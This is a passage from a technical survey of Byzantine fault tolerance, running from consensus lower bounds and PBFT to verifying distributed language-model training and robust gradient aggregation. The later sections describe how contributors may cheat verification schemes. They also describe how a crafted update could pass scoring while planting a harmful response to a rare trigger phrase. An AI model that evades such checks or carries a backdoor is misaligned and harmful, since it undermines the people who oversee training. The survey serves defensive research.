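Suppose an algorithm needed only f rounds. Dolev and Strong start from a run in which every machine is honest and the sender's value is 1, and change it one message at a time until the sender sends nothing. They arrange the changes so that there are never more than f faulty machines and at least one honest machine receives the same messages before and after each change. That machine must decide as it did before, and the other honest machines must agree with it, so the decision is still 1 when the sender sends nothing. The same argument, starting from a run in which the sender's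 value is 0, shows that the decision must be 0 when the sender sends nothing. This is a contradiction, because the other machines receive the same messages in both cases. The proof works even if faulty machines never send false messages and only fail to pass messages on.

Signatures therefore reduce the number of messages needed, but not the number of rounds. SM(f) can need as many messages as OM(f), but Dolev and Strong reduced the number to the order of n². Two different orders signed by the commander prove that he is a traitor, so a lieutenant never needs to pass on a third. If f + 1 lieutenants relay messages for everyone else, the number falls to the order of nf, but the algorithm needs one more round.

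### Broadcasting a value and taking a vote

In the original problem, however, a majority of traitors can defeat the loyal generals even when messages are signed. Each general could broadcast his observation with SM(f), and they could then take a vote. All the loyal generals would hold the same list and adopt the same plan, which satisfies condition A. But a signature proves who sent a value, not that the value is true, so traitors can sign false observations. If they are in the majority, they can outvote the loyal generals and impose a bad plan, so condition B fails.

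No voting rule can tolerate Byzantine faults in half the machines. Suppose there are 2f machines, up to f of them Byzantine, each with an input of 0 or 1. Whenever all the honest machines have the same input, they must output it. Divide the machines into two halves, P and Q, where those in P have input 0 and those in Q have input 1, and suppose they all follow the protocol. The machines in P would receive the same messages if the machines in Q were Byzantine and falsely acted as if they had input 1. In that case all the honest machines would have input 0, so P must output 0. By the same reasoning, Q must output 1. The two halves therefore disagree even though all the machines are honest and no messages were forged.

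With 2f + 1 machines, of which at most f are faulty, the machines can broadcast their inputs and take the majority. At least f + 1 of them are honest, so if all the honest machines have the same input, that input wins the vote. One sender's value can reach everyone correctly without an honest majority, but a vote over everyone's inputs requires n ≥ 2f + 1.

In a synchronous system with signed messages, the honest majority is unnecessary if a separate sender has signed the machines' inputs. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), by Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, makes this assumption in a technical remark, and so reports that consensus is possible with any number of Byzantine machines even though each machine has its own input. The signatures prevent a Byzantine machine from claiming an input it was never given. In the example above, the machines in Q could show a signed 1,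 so P would know that the inputs really differed and would not be bound to output 0. Generals who observe the enemy themselves and workers that compute their own gradients have no such sender, so they need the honest majority.

### No limit on message delay

Both OM and SM require a lieutenant to know when to stop waiting. Lamport and colleagues calculate this from the longest time μ that a message can take and the largest difference τ between two honest machines' clocks. In SM(m), a lieutenant waits for a message with k signatures until k(μ + τ) after the start. An asynchronous system has no μ, so however long the lieutenant waits, the message may still be on its way.

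*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision in an asynchronous system if even one machine may crash. The result holds even when no machine is Byzantine and the network eventually delivers every message exactly once and without errors. It also holds when only one honest machine has to decide eventually, provided that no two decide differently and that both 0 and 1 are possible outcomes.

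The proof shows how the machines can remain undecided forever. Fischer and colleagues call the state of all the machines, together with the messages in transit, a configuration. A configuration is bivalent if the system can still reach either decision.

At least one starting configuration is bivalent, meaning that it can lead to either decision. Suppose instead that the inputs always determined the decision. Some lists of inputs would lead to 0 and others to 1. Changing one machine's input at a time can turn any list into any other, so two lists that differ only in the input of one machine, p, must lead to different decisions. But p might crash before it does anything. The other machines would then have to decide without it, and they would make the same decision for both lists, which is a contradiction.

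Fischer and colleagues then show that the system can always stay bivalent. Take any bivalent configuration and any message waiting for some machine p. They claim that p can receive this message, perhaps after some other steps, with both decisions still possible afterwards. If this were false, there would be two configurations, X and Y, with Y just one step after X, such that delivering the message in X commits the system to one decision and delivering it in Y commits it to the other. The step from X to Y belongs either to another machine or to p:

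- If another machine takes it, the order of that step and the delivery makes no difference. The system could deliver the message first, which commits it to one decision, and then take the step and find itself committed to the other. This is impossible.
- If p takes it, suppose that p falls silent at X. The others have to decide without it, because it may have crashed. But p may only be slow. Once they have decided, it can wake up and either receive the message at once or take the other step first. One of these commits the system to 0 and the other to 1, although the others have already made their decision. This is impossible too.

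So a bivalent system can keep delivering messages and remain bivalent. Fischer and colleagues construct a run in which the machines take turns, each receives its oldest waiting message on its turn, and they never reach a decision. Every message arrives and no machine crashes. The machines fail to decide only because they have to allow for a crash.

A crash is harmful here only because it can happen at any moment. Fischer and colleagues also give a protocol that works in the same asynchronous setting if more than half of the machines are running at the start and none of those crashes later, even if nobody knows in advance which machines are dead. Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer extended the impossibility result in *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus*, showing that one crash can still prevent a decision when message delay is limited but there is no limit on how much faster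 one machine may run than another.

Fischer and colleagues suggested weaker requirements for consensus, such as that the machines decide with probability 1, and did not conclude that consensus is impossible in practice. Randomised protocols meet this requirement by having a machine toss a coin when the messages it has received don't clearly favour either value. Unlucky coins and delays can postpone the decision, but every round has some chance that enough coins match to settle it. A run could still go on for ever, but the probability of this is zero. The coins affect only how long the machines take, and the honest ones never make different decisions. Ben-Or published a protocol of this kind in 1983, and Bracha followed in 1984 with one that tolerates f Byzantine machines out of 3f + 1, the smallest total possible for any asynchronous protocol.

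### Delays with an unknown limit

Most real networks usually deliver messages promptly, but sometimes fail to for an unpredictable length of time. Dwork and colleagues call such systems, which fall between synchronous and completely asynchronous, partially synchronous, and define them in two ways. In the first, message delay has a fixed limit that the protocol's designer does not know. In the second, the designer knows the limit, but it holds only from some unknown moment onwards, called the global stabilization time.

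Dwork and colleagues reject guessing a limit and treating every machine that exceeds it as faulty. If the guess is too low, all the machines may soon count as faulty, and the protocol then guarantees nothing. They want protocols in which the honest machines never disagree, however late the messages are, and all decide once the network has settled down. The second definition provides both properties. Any disagreement in an asynchronous network would occur at some definite time, and the global stabilization time might come later than that. So a protocol that is correct for every possible stabilization time can never produce a disagreement.

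This requires 3f + 1 machines, even with signatures. To show that 3f are too few, Dwork and colleagues divide them into three groups, P, Q and R, of at most f machines each, and consider three situations:

- Every machine has input 0, and the machines in R are dead. P and Q have to decide without R, and they decide on 0.
- Every machine has input 1, and the machines in P are dead. Q and R decide on 1.
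- The machines in P have input 0, those in R have input 1, and those in Q are Byzantine. Q behaves towards P as in the first situation and towards R as in the second. All messages between P and R take so long that both groups decide before any arrive.

In the third situation, the honest machines disagree. P decides on 0 because it receives the same messages as when R was dead, and R decides on 1 because it receives the same messages as when P was dead.

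Q signs conflicting messages for P and R with its own signatures, so it doesn't need to forge any. In a synchronous system, P and R would compare these messages and catch Q, just as the two lieutenants caught the commander in SM(1). Here, they can compare the messages only after they have decided. Neither group could have waited to hear from the other, because the other might have crashed.

A synchronous system can tolerate any number of crashes, but a partially synchronous one needs 2f + 1 machines to tolerate f. With only 2f, each half might assume the other had crashed and decide on its own. If messages always arrive on time and only the speed of the machines is uncertain, 2f + 1 machines are also enough to tolerate f Byzantine faults with signatures, again provided that a separate sender has signed the inputs. The requirement rises to 3f + 1 when messages can be late.

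Dwork and colleagues' protocols work with 3f + 1 machines, with or without signatures. In the simplest versions, the honest machines decide within 4(n + 1) rounds after stabilization if they use signatures, and within 6(n + 1) if they don't.

### Quorums in Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Castro and Liskov (1999) turned these ideas into a working system. Several machines, called replicas, each keep a copy of a service such as a file system, and all the honest replicas must carry out clients' requests in the same order. To agree on that order, they wait for messages from a quorum, a set of replicas large enough that any two quorums share at least one honest replica.

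The size of a quorum follows from a short calculation, which Castro and Liskov, in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, illustrate with a client that writes a value and another that later reads it. Up to f of the n replicas may never answer, so the service has to be able to proceed after hearing from n − f. The same is true of the read. Two sets of n − f machines have at least

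2(n − f) − n = n − 2f

machines in common. But the replicas that failed to answer may have been honest and slow, in which case all f Byzantine ones may be among those in common. That leaves only n − 3f that are certain to be honest. There has to be at least one, or the read might miss the value that the client wrote. So n must be at least 3f + 1.

With exactly 3f + 1 replicas, a quorum has 2f + 1 members. Any two quorums share at least f + 1 replicas, of which at most f are Byzantine, so at least one shared replica is not Byzantine. For f = 1, there are four replicas and quorums of three, and any two quorums share at least two replicas. With three replicas and quorums of two, the only shared replica might be Byzantine and send each quorum a different message.

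The replicas use quorums to agree on the order of requests. One replica, the primary, gives each request a number, but a Byzantine primary might give the same number to two requests. Castro and Liskov prevent this with a protocol in three phases:

1. Pre-prepare. The primary proposes a number for a request to the other replicas.
2. Prepare. A replica that accepts the proposal tells all the others. It never accepts two different requests with the same number from the same primary. Once a replica has matching messages from a quorum, it holds a certificate for the request.
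3. Commit. The replica announces that it has a certificate. When it has such announcements from a quorum, it carries out the request as soon as it has dealt with all those that have lower numbers.

Two requests can't both obtain certificates for the same number from the same primary, because their quorums would share an honest replica, and an honest replica won't accept both. The commit phase is there in case the primary fails and another replica takes over. The new primary collects reports from a quorum before it assigns any numbers. If an honest replica has carried out a request, a quorum has announced certificates for it, so at least one honest replica in the new primary's quorum will report it. A client accepts a result when f + 1 replicas have sent the same result, since at least one of them is honest.

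The replicas use time limits only to replace a primary that seems to have failed. If the limit is too short, they replace a good primary, which causes a delay but doesn't break agreement. They double the limit after each failed attempt to change the primary, so it eventually exceeds the real delay unless delays keep growing too. The replicas take turns as primary, so at most f in a row can be Byzantine.

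Castro and Liskov used signatures only for the messages that accompany a change of primary. For all other messages, each pair of machines uses a shared secret key to compute a short code for each message. A third party can't use the code to verify who sent the message, so these count as oral messages. On a 200 MHz processor, computing a code took about 10 microseconds and computing a signature took 43 milliseconds. Their later version doesn't use signatures to prove anything to third parties, and it still needs only 3f + 1 replicas. This agrees with what Dwork and colleagues found, that signatures don't reduce the number of machines needed in such networks.

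### What f counts

All these limits assume a fixed list of members. In the 1999 system, the replicas are numbered from 0 to n − 1 and know one another's public keys. An attacker who could join under any number of names could control more than f members, whatever the value of f.

The limits also don't measure how likely it is that more than f machines fail. Castro and Liskov assume that replicas fail independently, and they note that ensuring this takes some effort when there are attackers. They recommend that each replica run a different implementation of the service and a different operating system, with its own administrator and root password. If all the replicas contain the same bug, one attack may take over them all, and having more replicas makes little difference.

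Castro and Liskov's later version periodically restores every replica, whether or not anyone suspects it is faulty. The system can then survive any number of faults over its lifetime, as long as no more than f replicas fail within the same short period, which can be a few minutes.

For a fixed list of machines that can all communicate directly, the limits are:

| Assumptions | Minimum n | Reason |
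|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, oral messages | 3f + 1 | A Byzantine machine can misreport what others told it. |
| Synchronous, signed messages, one sender's broadcast | f + 2 | Nobody can forge the sender's value, and with fewer machines there may be no two honest ones to agree. |
| Synchronous, signed messages, vote over all inputs | 2f + 1 | Byzantine machines can sign false inputs, so the honest ones must outnumber them. |
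| Asynchronous, deterministic protocol | Impossible if even one machine may crash | The others cannot tell a crashed machine from a slow one. |
| Asynchronous, randomised protocol, Byzantine faults | 3f + 1 | Two sets of n − f machines must share an honest one. |
| Partially synchronous, crash faults only | 2f + 1 | Otherwise each half may take the other for dead. |
| Partially synchronous, Byzantine faults, with or without signatures | 3f + 1 | Proof that a machine lied may arrive after the decision. |

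## Why not run training through a standard consensus protocol?

A consensus protocol can make all the honest machines hold the same model, but it can't verify that an update to that model is correct. To check an update, a machine has to repeat at least part of the computation, which takes time and requires the data that the update came from.

### Agreeing on data or agreeing on updates

The standard way to build a fault-tolerant service is state machine replication. A state machine is a program whose next state depends only on its current state and its next input. If several replicas start in the same state and apply the same inputs in the same order, they end up in the same state. The consensus protocol therefore only has to settle the order of the inputs, as it did for client requests in Castro and Liskov's system.

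Blanchard and colleagues find that neither of the two obvious ways to run training through a standard consensus protocol works. Training looks like a good fit because the state is the model's parameters, and each training step turns the current parameters into new ones. But the machines also need to decide what counts as an input, and the two ways differ in that choice.

The machines could agree on a sample of data and then each compute the update themselves. A Byzantine machine could then do little harm, because the honest ones wouldn't use its results. However, every machine would have to receive the whole sample and do all the work. If ten machines shared a batch of 1,000 examples, each would have to process all 1,000 instead of the usual 100, so the step would take at least as long as on one machine.

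Alternatively, one machine could propose an update and the others could agree to apply it. This takes much less work, but the honest machines cannot check that the proposer computed the update from real data. If a Byzantine machine proposes a false gradient, the honest machines all apply it, which satisfies agreement (condition A) but not robustness (condition B).

A replicated file system avoids this dilemma because its operations take little computation, so every replica can carry out every request. In training, the operation is the computationally demanding part, and the reason for using many machines is to divide it among them.

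*Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis, 2019) raises two further objections. Agreement takes several rounds of communication in every training step, and with large models this can cancel out the time saved by distributing the work. Replicated workers also have to use the same batch of data, which is a problem if the data are private.

### Computing each gradient 2f + 1 times

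If there is a trusted server, not every machine has to compute every gradient, as long as a majority of those computing each one are honest. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) developed this idea into a training system. In its simplest version, the server divides the workers into groups of 2f + 1 and gives all the members of a group the same share of the batch. Each member returns the sum of its gradients, and the server adds up the majority values from the groups. Even if all f Byzantine workers are in one group, its f + 1 honest members outvote them.

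For example, 21 workers that must tolerate f = 3 form three groups of seven. Each worker processes a third of the batch instead of one twenty-first, so the total computation is seven times as large.

Chen, Wang and colleagues prove that, however the workers encode their results, the server can't always recover the exact sum unless at least 2f + 1 workers compute each gradient. If only 2f workers computed some gradient, they could split into two equal halves, and the server couldn't tell which half had sent false results. A second version of DRACO requires the same amount of repetition but doesn't need groups. It arranges the gradients in a circle and assigns each worker 2f + 1 consecutive ones. Each worker sends a weighted combination of its gradients, and the server uses these combinations to identify the workers that sent false results.

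In return, the server gets exactly the update it would have computed if every worker had been honest. Any proof that the training method converges without Byzantine workers therefore still applies, with no extra assumptions about the model or how much the honest gradients vary.

DRACO's extra computation slowed training in an experiment where 45 workers, five of them Byzantine, trained an image-recognition network called ResNet-152. Computing the gradients took 20.8 seconds per step with DRACO and 1.6 seconds in ordinary training, slightly more than the elevenfold increase that the theory predicts. The whole step took about 68 seconds with DRACO, 30 in ordinary training, and 254 when the server combined the vectors by their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Communication took up more than half of DRACO's step and nearly all of the ordinary one, so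 DRACO would be much slower relative to ordinary training in a run where computation takes most of the time.

The method also scales badly if the number of Byzantine workers grows with the size of the system. If a fifth of the workers may be Byzantine, each worker has to process about two-fifths of the batch, whether there are 50 workers or 5,000. Training is then at most about two and a half times as fast as on a single machine. As the fraction approaches a half, every worker processes nearly the whole batch, which is the full replication that Blanchard and colleagues rejected.

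### Why honest machines get different results

DRACO's majority vote assumes that honest workers with the same data send exactly the same vector. In practice, rounding often makes their vectors differ. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) explains that a computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 and adds 0.4, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

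Most machine learning runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which split long sums among many parallel threads. GPUs with different numbers of cores or amounts of memory may split them differently, and so add the numbers in a different order. Even on the same GPU, the order can depend on how the numbers are arranged in memory. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) adds that software versions matter too, and that small differences can grow over a language model's long series of calculations.

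So a server that looks for identical vectors may not find a majority even if every worker is honest. It could treat vectors as equal when they are close enough, but then a Byzantine worker could shift its vector by up to the permitted difference at every step, and the server might not get the exact result.

The alternative is to make all the machines add in the same order. Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that does this. In a matrix multiplication, for instance, each entry of the result is a separate sum. RepOps lets the GPU work on many entries at once but carries out each sum in a fixed order. Training a language model with one billion parameters took 67% longer this way on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on the smaller T4. RepOps supported only 32-bit numbers and single-GPU programs, but large models need many GPUs, and developers commonly train them with shorter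 numbers to save memory.

### Recomputing a sample

A checker can save work by recomputing only some of the contributions. If it picks 5% of them at random, a worker that cheats on 60 contributions has about a 95% chance of being caught, since the probability that all 60 go unchecked is 0.95⁶⁰, or roughly 5%. Deposits can make such cheating unprofitable. If a worker saves c by skipping a computation but loses a deposit D with probability q, it loses money on average when qD is greater than c.

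Checking a random 5% of gradients and taking the deposit of any worker caught cheating works well against workers who cheat to save effort. But a worker who wants to ruin the model may not mind losing the deposit, and if the server averages the gradients, a single false one may be enough. That gradient has a 95% chance of going unchecked.

The checker can also choose to repeat the parts of training that look most suspicious. In Proof-of-Learning, a scheme from 2021, the trainer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, during the run. The checker then repeats the stretches in which the parameters changed most, assuming that honest training usually changes them gradually. But researchers have since demonstrated practical attacks on this kind of check, and Arun and colleagues think it may be suitable only for low-stakes tasks.

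Cryptographic proofs give much stronger guarantees. A worker can use one to convince anyone that it ran a program correctly, and checking the proof takes little effort. But Arun and colleagues estimate that producing the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. For a network with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, proving a single training step takes about 15 minutes.

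### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Verde gets strong guarantees with much less overhead by comparing the work of different machines. A client gives the same training job to two or more providers and accepts the result if they all agree. If they don't, a referee looks for the first point where their computations diverged. The client can be the referee, even without a computer powerful enough to train the model. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proposed this approach for ordinary programs in 2013, calling it refereed delegation.

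With two trainers, the dispute proceeds as follows:

1. Each trainer sends the referee hashes of its checkpoints. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and in practice any change to the data changes it. The referee finds the last checkpoint on which the trainers agree. They repeat the stretch of training that follows it, saving checkpoints more often, until they have narrowed the disagreement to a single step.
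2. The trainers break that step down into operations, such as matrix multiplications, and send hashes that cover each operation's inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation where the hashes differ.
3. If the trainers disagree about what the operation is or what its inputs are, the referee can settle the matter from the model's specification and the earlier hashes. If they agree on these but claim different outputs, the referee has to settle the output, for example by carrying out the operation itself.

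Suppose the trainers save 20 checkpoints during a run of 8,000 steps, one every 400 steps. The first comparison narrows the dispute to 400 steps. The trainers rerun those steps, saving a checkpoint every 20 steps, and a second comparison narrows the dispute to 20 steps. They then rerun those 20, saving a checkpoint after each. Altogether, they rerun 420 steps, about 5% of the run. For a model with eight billion parameters, 20 checkpoints take up a few hundred gigabytes. Saving 100 checkpoints at each level would reduce the rerun to about 1% but require several terabytes.

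The referee doesn't count votes, so an honest trainer wins even if it is the only one. A dishonest trainer with a different result must have departed from the correct computation at some operation, which the referee can find and check. The client therefore needs only f + 1 trainers to be sure of including an honest one, whereas a majority vote would need 2f + 1. For f = 3, this means computing everything four times instead of seven. But if all the trainers are dishonest, they can agree on the same false result and there will be no dispute. Arun and colleagues therefore want trainers that are unlikely to collude or suffer the same fault, as they might if they all rented machines in one data centre.

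Verde needs RepOps because rounding could otherwise give two honest trainers different results, and the referee would declare one of them dishonest. Arun and colleagues put the total computation, including the duplicated work and RepOps, at less than ten times that of running the job once. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources the model requires.

### Checking text from a language model

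TOPLOC instead checks whether a provider used a particular language model to generate a piece of text. Checking is faster than generating because a model has to produce its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, while a checker that already has the whole text can process all the tokens at once.

Ong and colleagues allow for some difference due to rounding. Just before choosing each token, the model computes a long vector called a hidden state. They found that the largest entries in this vector vary little from one GPU to another. For every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest entries of one hidden state, compressed to 258 bytes. The checker recomputes that hidden state and compares its entries with the recorded ones. One of its tests counts how many differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its scale, and rejects the text if more than 38 of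 the 128 do.

In the experiments, different GPUs and software never produced more than 28 such mismatches in an honest computation. Secretly adding a short instruction to praise tacos always produced at least 67. The method detected every substitution of a different model and never flagged an honest computation. For a model with 13 billion parameters, producing the record took 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking it took 81 milliseconds. A cryptographic proof for the same model took 986 seconds to produce and 803 seconds to check.

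The tolerance makes small changes to the model, such as very slight fine-tuning, much harder to catch. TOPLOC also can't detect a provider that generates the text with a small model and then runs the large model over it once to obtain the right hidden states.

### Training with contributors whom nobody has vetted

In 2025 and 2026, several projects trained language models partly on strangers' computers. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Outside contributors generated the attempts, which took about 4.5 times as much computation as the training itself. A trusted group of machines computed all the gradients.

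Trusted validators checked a random selection of the submissions with TOPLOC, usually within a minute, and producing the TOPLOC records slowed the contributors down by only about 1%. Further checks dealt with other ways of cheating:

- A contributor might use a small model to write the text. The large model would then give many of the chosen tokens a probability close to zero, so the validators looked for an unusual number of these.
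- A contributor might stop early to save effort. An attempt had to run to the maximum length or end with a stop token to which the model gave a probability above 0.1.
- A contributor might pick easy problems. A formula based on its address, the training step and the number of its earlier submissions determined which problems it had to attempt.

If a file failed, the system rejected it, fined the contributor and removed the contributor from the pool. Contributors also reported the rewards for their attempts, normally 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Jaghouar and colleagues describe only one check on these rewards, that they fall within set limits, and a false 1 would pass it.

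This division of labour suits reinforcement learning, where generating text takes most of the computation. When a model first learns from a large body of text, known as pre-training, most of the work is in computing the updates, so outsiders have to supply those. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, present a system called Gauntlet that judges an update by its effect and doesn't recompute it. A validator measures the model's loss L on some random data D, applies a contributor's update Δ with a small step size β, and measures the loss again:

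score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here θ is the current model, and a positive score means the update improved it. Exact recomputation would be unsuitable because Gauntlet pays contributors according to how useful they are and encourages them to improve on the standard procedure, for example by processing more data than required.

Some contributors might copy another's update and collect the payment. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each contributor its own data and compares the update's score on those data with its score on random data. An update should help more on the data its sender trained on, so a contributor whose updates show no such difference over time loses standing. In each round of a run that trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the validators could test five contributors this way, and the model used the updates of the 15 contributors with the best records.

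Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a harmful update may score well, and that a contributor with a good record may send one very large update before its score falls. They reduce the second risk by scaling all updates to the same size before combining them. In this version, a single validator also chose the best contributors, so the system still had something like a trusted server.

Gauntlet later supported a much larger run. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that they trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, with contributors who could join and leave freely. They contrast it with two smaller internet-based runs, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, which accepted only approved participants. Each Covenant-72B contributor needed at least eight high-end GPUs, trained for 30 steps on its own machines, and then sent the overall change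 in the parameters. The system scaled these changes using their median size.

The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in the usual way on nearly twice as many tokens. So any faults that occurred did not ruin the run. A Byzantine guarantee is stronger than this result, because it has to hold against an attacker who knows the scoring method and designs updates to get past it. Such an update could lower the loss on ordinary text while teaching the model a harmful response to a rare phrase.

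### Private data

Exact checking is possible when someone else can have the same data, honest machines can reproduce each other's arithmetic, and there is enough computing power to do some of the work twice. A company that trains on its own data in its own data centre can meet these conditions by spending more on computing, and so can an open project that uses public text. Recomputing generated text at random takes less computing power and can tolerate small rounding differences, but the checker still needs to know the contributor's input.

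In federated learning, the data stay on people's phones, so nobody else can repeat a worker's computation. A cryptographic proof could in principle let others check the computation without seeing the data. But even if such proofs were easy to produce, they would show only that a worker had computed its gradient correctly from some set of data. A Byzantine worker could make up the data and then follow the procedure, much as a traitorous general can sign a false observation.

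Gauntlet's score doesn't require a contributor's data, because the validator can use its own. However, an honest worker with unusual data might score badly, because its update may mainly improve the model on examples the validator doesn't have. Without any test data, the server can only compare the workers' vectors with each other and limit the influence of outliers.

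## How many adversarial workers can a trusted server tolerate?

A server that can only compare the workers' vectors with one another can tolerate f Byzantine workers if it has at least 2f + 1 workers. Rules such as the median keep the update near the honest workers' average, at a distance that depends on the fraction of Byzantine workers and on how much the honest vectors differ. Averaging all the vectors doesn't work, because a single Byzantine worker could then choose the update.

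### One worker can control the average

The mean is an example of a linear rule, in which the server multiplies each vector Vᵢ by a fixed weight λᵢ and adds up the results. For the mean, every weight is 1/n. Blanchard and colleagues prove in one line that no linear rule with non-zero weights tolerates even one Byzantine worker. Suppose that worker n is Byzantine and wants the result to be some vector U. It sends

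Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

When the server multiplies this by λₙ and adds the other terms, everything except U cancels out.

For example, if five honest workers report 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6, which add up to 5.9, a sixth, Byzantine worker can make the mean −1 by reporting −11.9. If there are more honest workers, or the server gives the Byzantine worker a smaller weight, that worker can still succeed by sending a number larger in magnitude. A weight of zero would stop it, but the server would have to know which worker is Byzantine. The Byzantine worker needs to know the other vectors to produce U exactly, but without them it can still push the update as far off as it likes by sending a large enough vector.

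### From 3f + 1 generals to 2f + 1 workers

The generals need 3f + 1 members because a traitor can tell different generals different things. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) reports that in most research on training with a server, workers communicate only with the server. A Byzantine worker can therefore lie only to the server. A trusted server ensures agreement (condition A), so only robustness (condition B) remains, and that requires more than half of the workers to be honest.

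*Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) points out that peers can simulate the server, and so do without it, if n is greater than 3f. They do this by sending every vector with a Byzantine broadcast protocol, such as the one the generals use.

A trusted server can't tolerate f Byzantine workers out of 2f, for much the same reason that no vote can tolerate Byzantine faults in half the machines. If half the workers send the vector a and the other half send b, either half may be the honest one, so the server can't determine whether the update should be a or b. Allowing some error doesn't help, because a and b can be any distance apart, and the update must be at least half that distance from one of them. Observing the workers for longer doesn't help either, because the Byzantine half can invent a dataset and follow the honest procedure on it throughout training,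 so the server still can't identify which half has the real data.

With 2f + 1 workers, the honest ones are a majority, but they rarely send identical vectors, so the server has to aim for something close to their average.

### How close the server can get

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a measure of this closeness called (f, κ)-robustness. Take any list of n vectors and any set S of n − f workers. Let x̄(S) be the mean of the vectors from S, and let Var(S) be their variance, which is their average squared distance from that mean. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for every such list and every such set,

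‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄(S)‖² ≤ κ · Var(S)

The condition has to hold for every S because the server doesn't know which n − f workers are honest. The condition doesn't restrict the other f vectors. If the honest vectors are all the same, their variance is zero and the rule must return that vector. Otherwise the error can be at most √κ times their standard deviation. The mean is not (f, κ)-robust for any κ, since one Byzantine worker can move it any distance while the honest variance stays the same.

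Blanchard and colleagues' earlier criterion requires the update to point, on average, in roughly the same direction as the true gradient. It assumes that the honest vectors are drawn independently from one distribution. The newer definition makes no assumption about where the vectors come from.

Ideally κ would be zero, but Allouah and colleagues prove that no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose that n − f workers send the number 0 and f workers send 1. The server might be in either of two situations:

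- The workers that sent 1 are Byzantine. The honest values are then all 0 and have no variance, so the rule must return 0.
- The workers that sent 1 are honest, and f of those that sent 0 are Byzantine. The honest values are then n − 2f zeros and f ones. Their mean is f/(n − f), and their variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)².

The rule can't distinguish these situations, so it returns 0 in both. In the situation where the ones are honest, its squared error is f²/(n − f)². Dividing this by the variance gives

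κ ≥ f/(n − 2f)

With ten workers, of whom two may be Byzantine, the list has eight zeros and two ones. If two of the zeros are false, the honest mean is 0.25 and the honest variance is 0.1875. Returning 0 then gives a squared error of 0.0625, a third of the variance, so κ is at least 1/3. For f = 3 the bound is 3/4. For f = 4 it is 2, so every rule can be wrong by at least 1.4 standard deviations of the honest vectors. For f = 5, the rule would have to return both 0 and 1 to be correct in both situations, which is impossible.

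In this argument, the Byzantine workers send the false value 0, but several honest workers also send 0, so the server has no outlier to find. The damage comes from ignoring the honest workers that sent 1, which the server has to do because they might have been the Byzantine ones.

### Median and trimmed mean

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the n values it receives for each parameter and takes the middle one. If n is greater than 2f, there is always an honest value at or below the median and one at or above it, so the f Byzantine workers can't push it outside the honest range. Sorting takes on the order of n log n operations for each of the d parameters, so the computation grows only slightly faster than the amount of data the server receives.

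The median can still discard updates from honest workers. Suppose three honest workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), because each has data that would change a different parameter. The median is 0 for every parameter, so the model doesn't change, although the mean would have changed all three.

The trimmed mean also sorts the values for each parameter, but it discards the f largest and the f smallest and averages the remaining n − 2f. Its cost is about the same. A Byzantine value can survive the trimming, but only if it lies between honest values that the server discarded. At least one of those is as far from the honest mean as the Byzantine value is. Allouah and colleagues use this to pair each surviving Byzantine value with a different discarded honest value that is at least as far out, which limits the total error. They prove that the trimmed mean is (f, κ)-robust with

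κ = 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)²

and *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) uses the same definition and coefficient. For the coordinate-wise median they prove κ = 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)².

The server has to choose f in advance to use the trimmed mean, but not to use the median. If f is too small, a large false value can end up in the average, and if f is too large, the server throws away honest data unnecessarily.

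### Geometric median

The geometric median is the vector with the smallest total distance to all n vectors. With only one parameter it is the same as the ordinary median, but with more parameters the two can differ. In the example with three honest workers, the geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is also the mean.

The honest workers limit how far the others can move it. Suppose the server starts at the honest mean and moves a distance D. Its distance to each Byzantine vector falls by at most D. Its distance to each honest vector rises by at least D minus twice that vector's distance from the honest mean. Since n − f workers are honest and f are not, the total distance changes by at least

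(n − 2f)D − 2 × (the sum of the honest vectors' distances from their mean)

The geometric median has the smallest total distance, so this expression can't be positive for the move to the median. D is therefore at most 2(n − f)/(n − 2f) times the average honest distance. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) uses the result in this form. Squaring the bound gives the same κ as for the coordinate-wise median.

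In general no formula gives the geometric median exactly, so the server has to approximate it in repeated passes. Each pass takes on the order of nd operations, and a more accurate answer requires more passes.

### Krum

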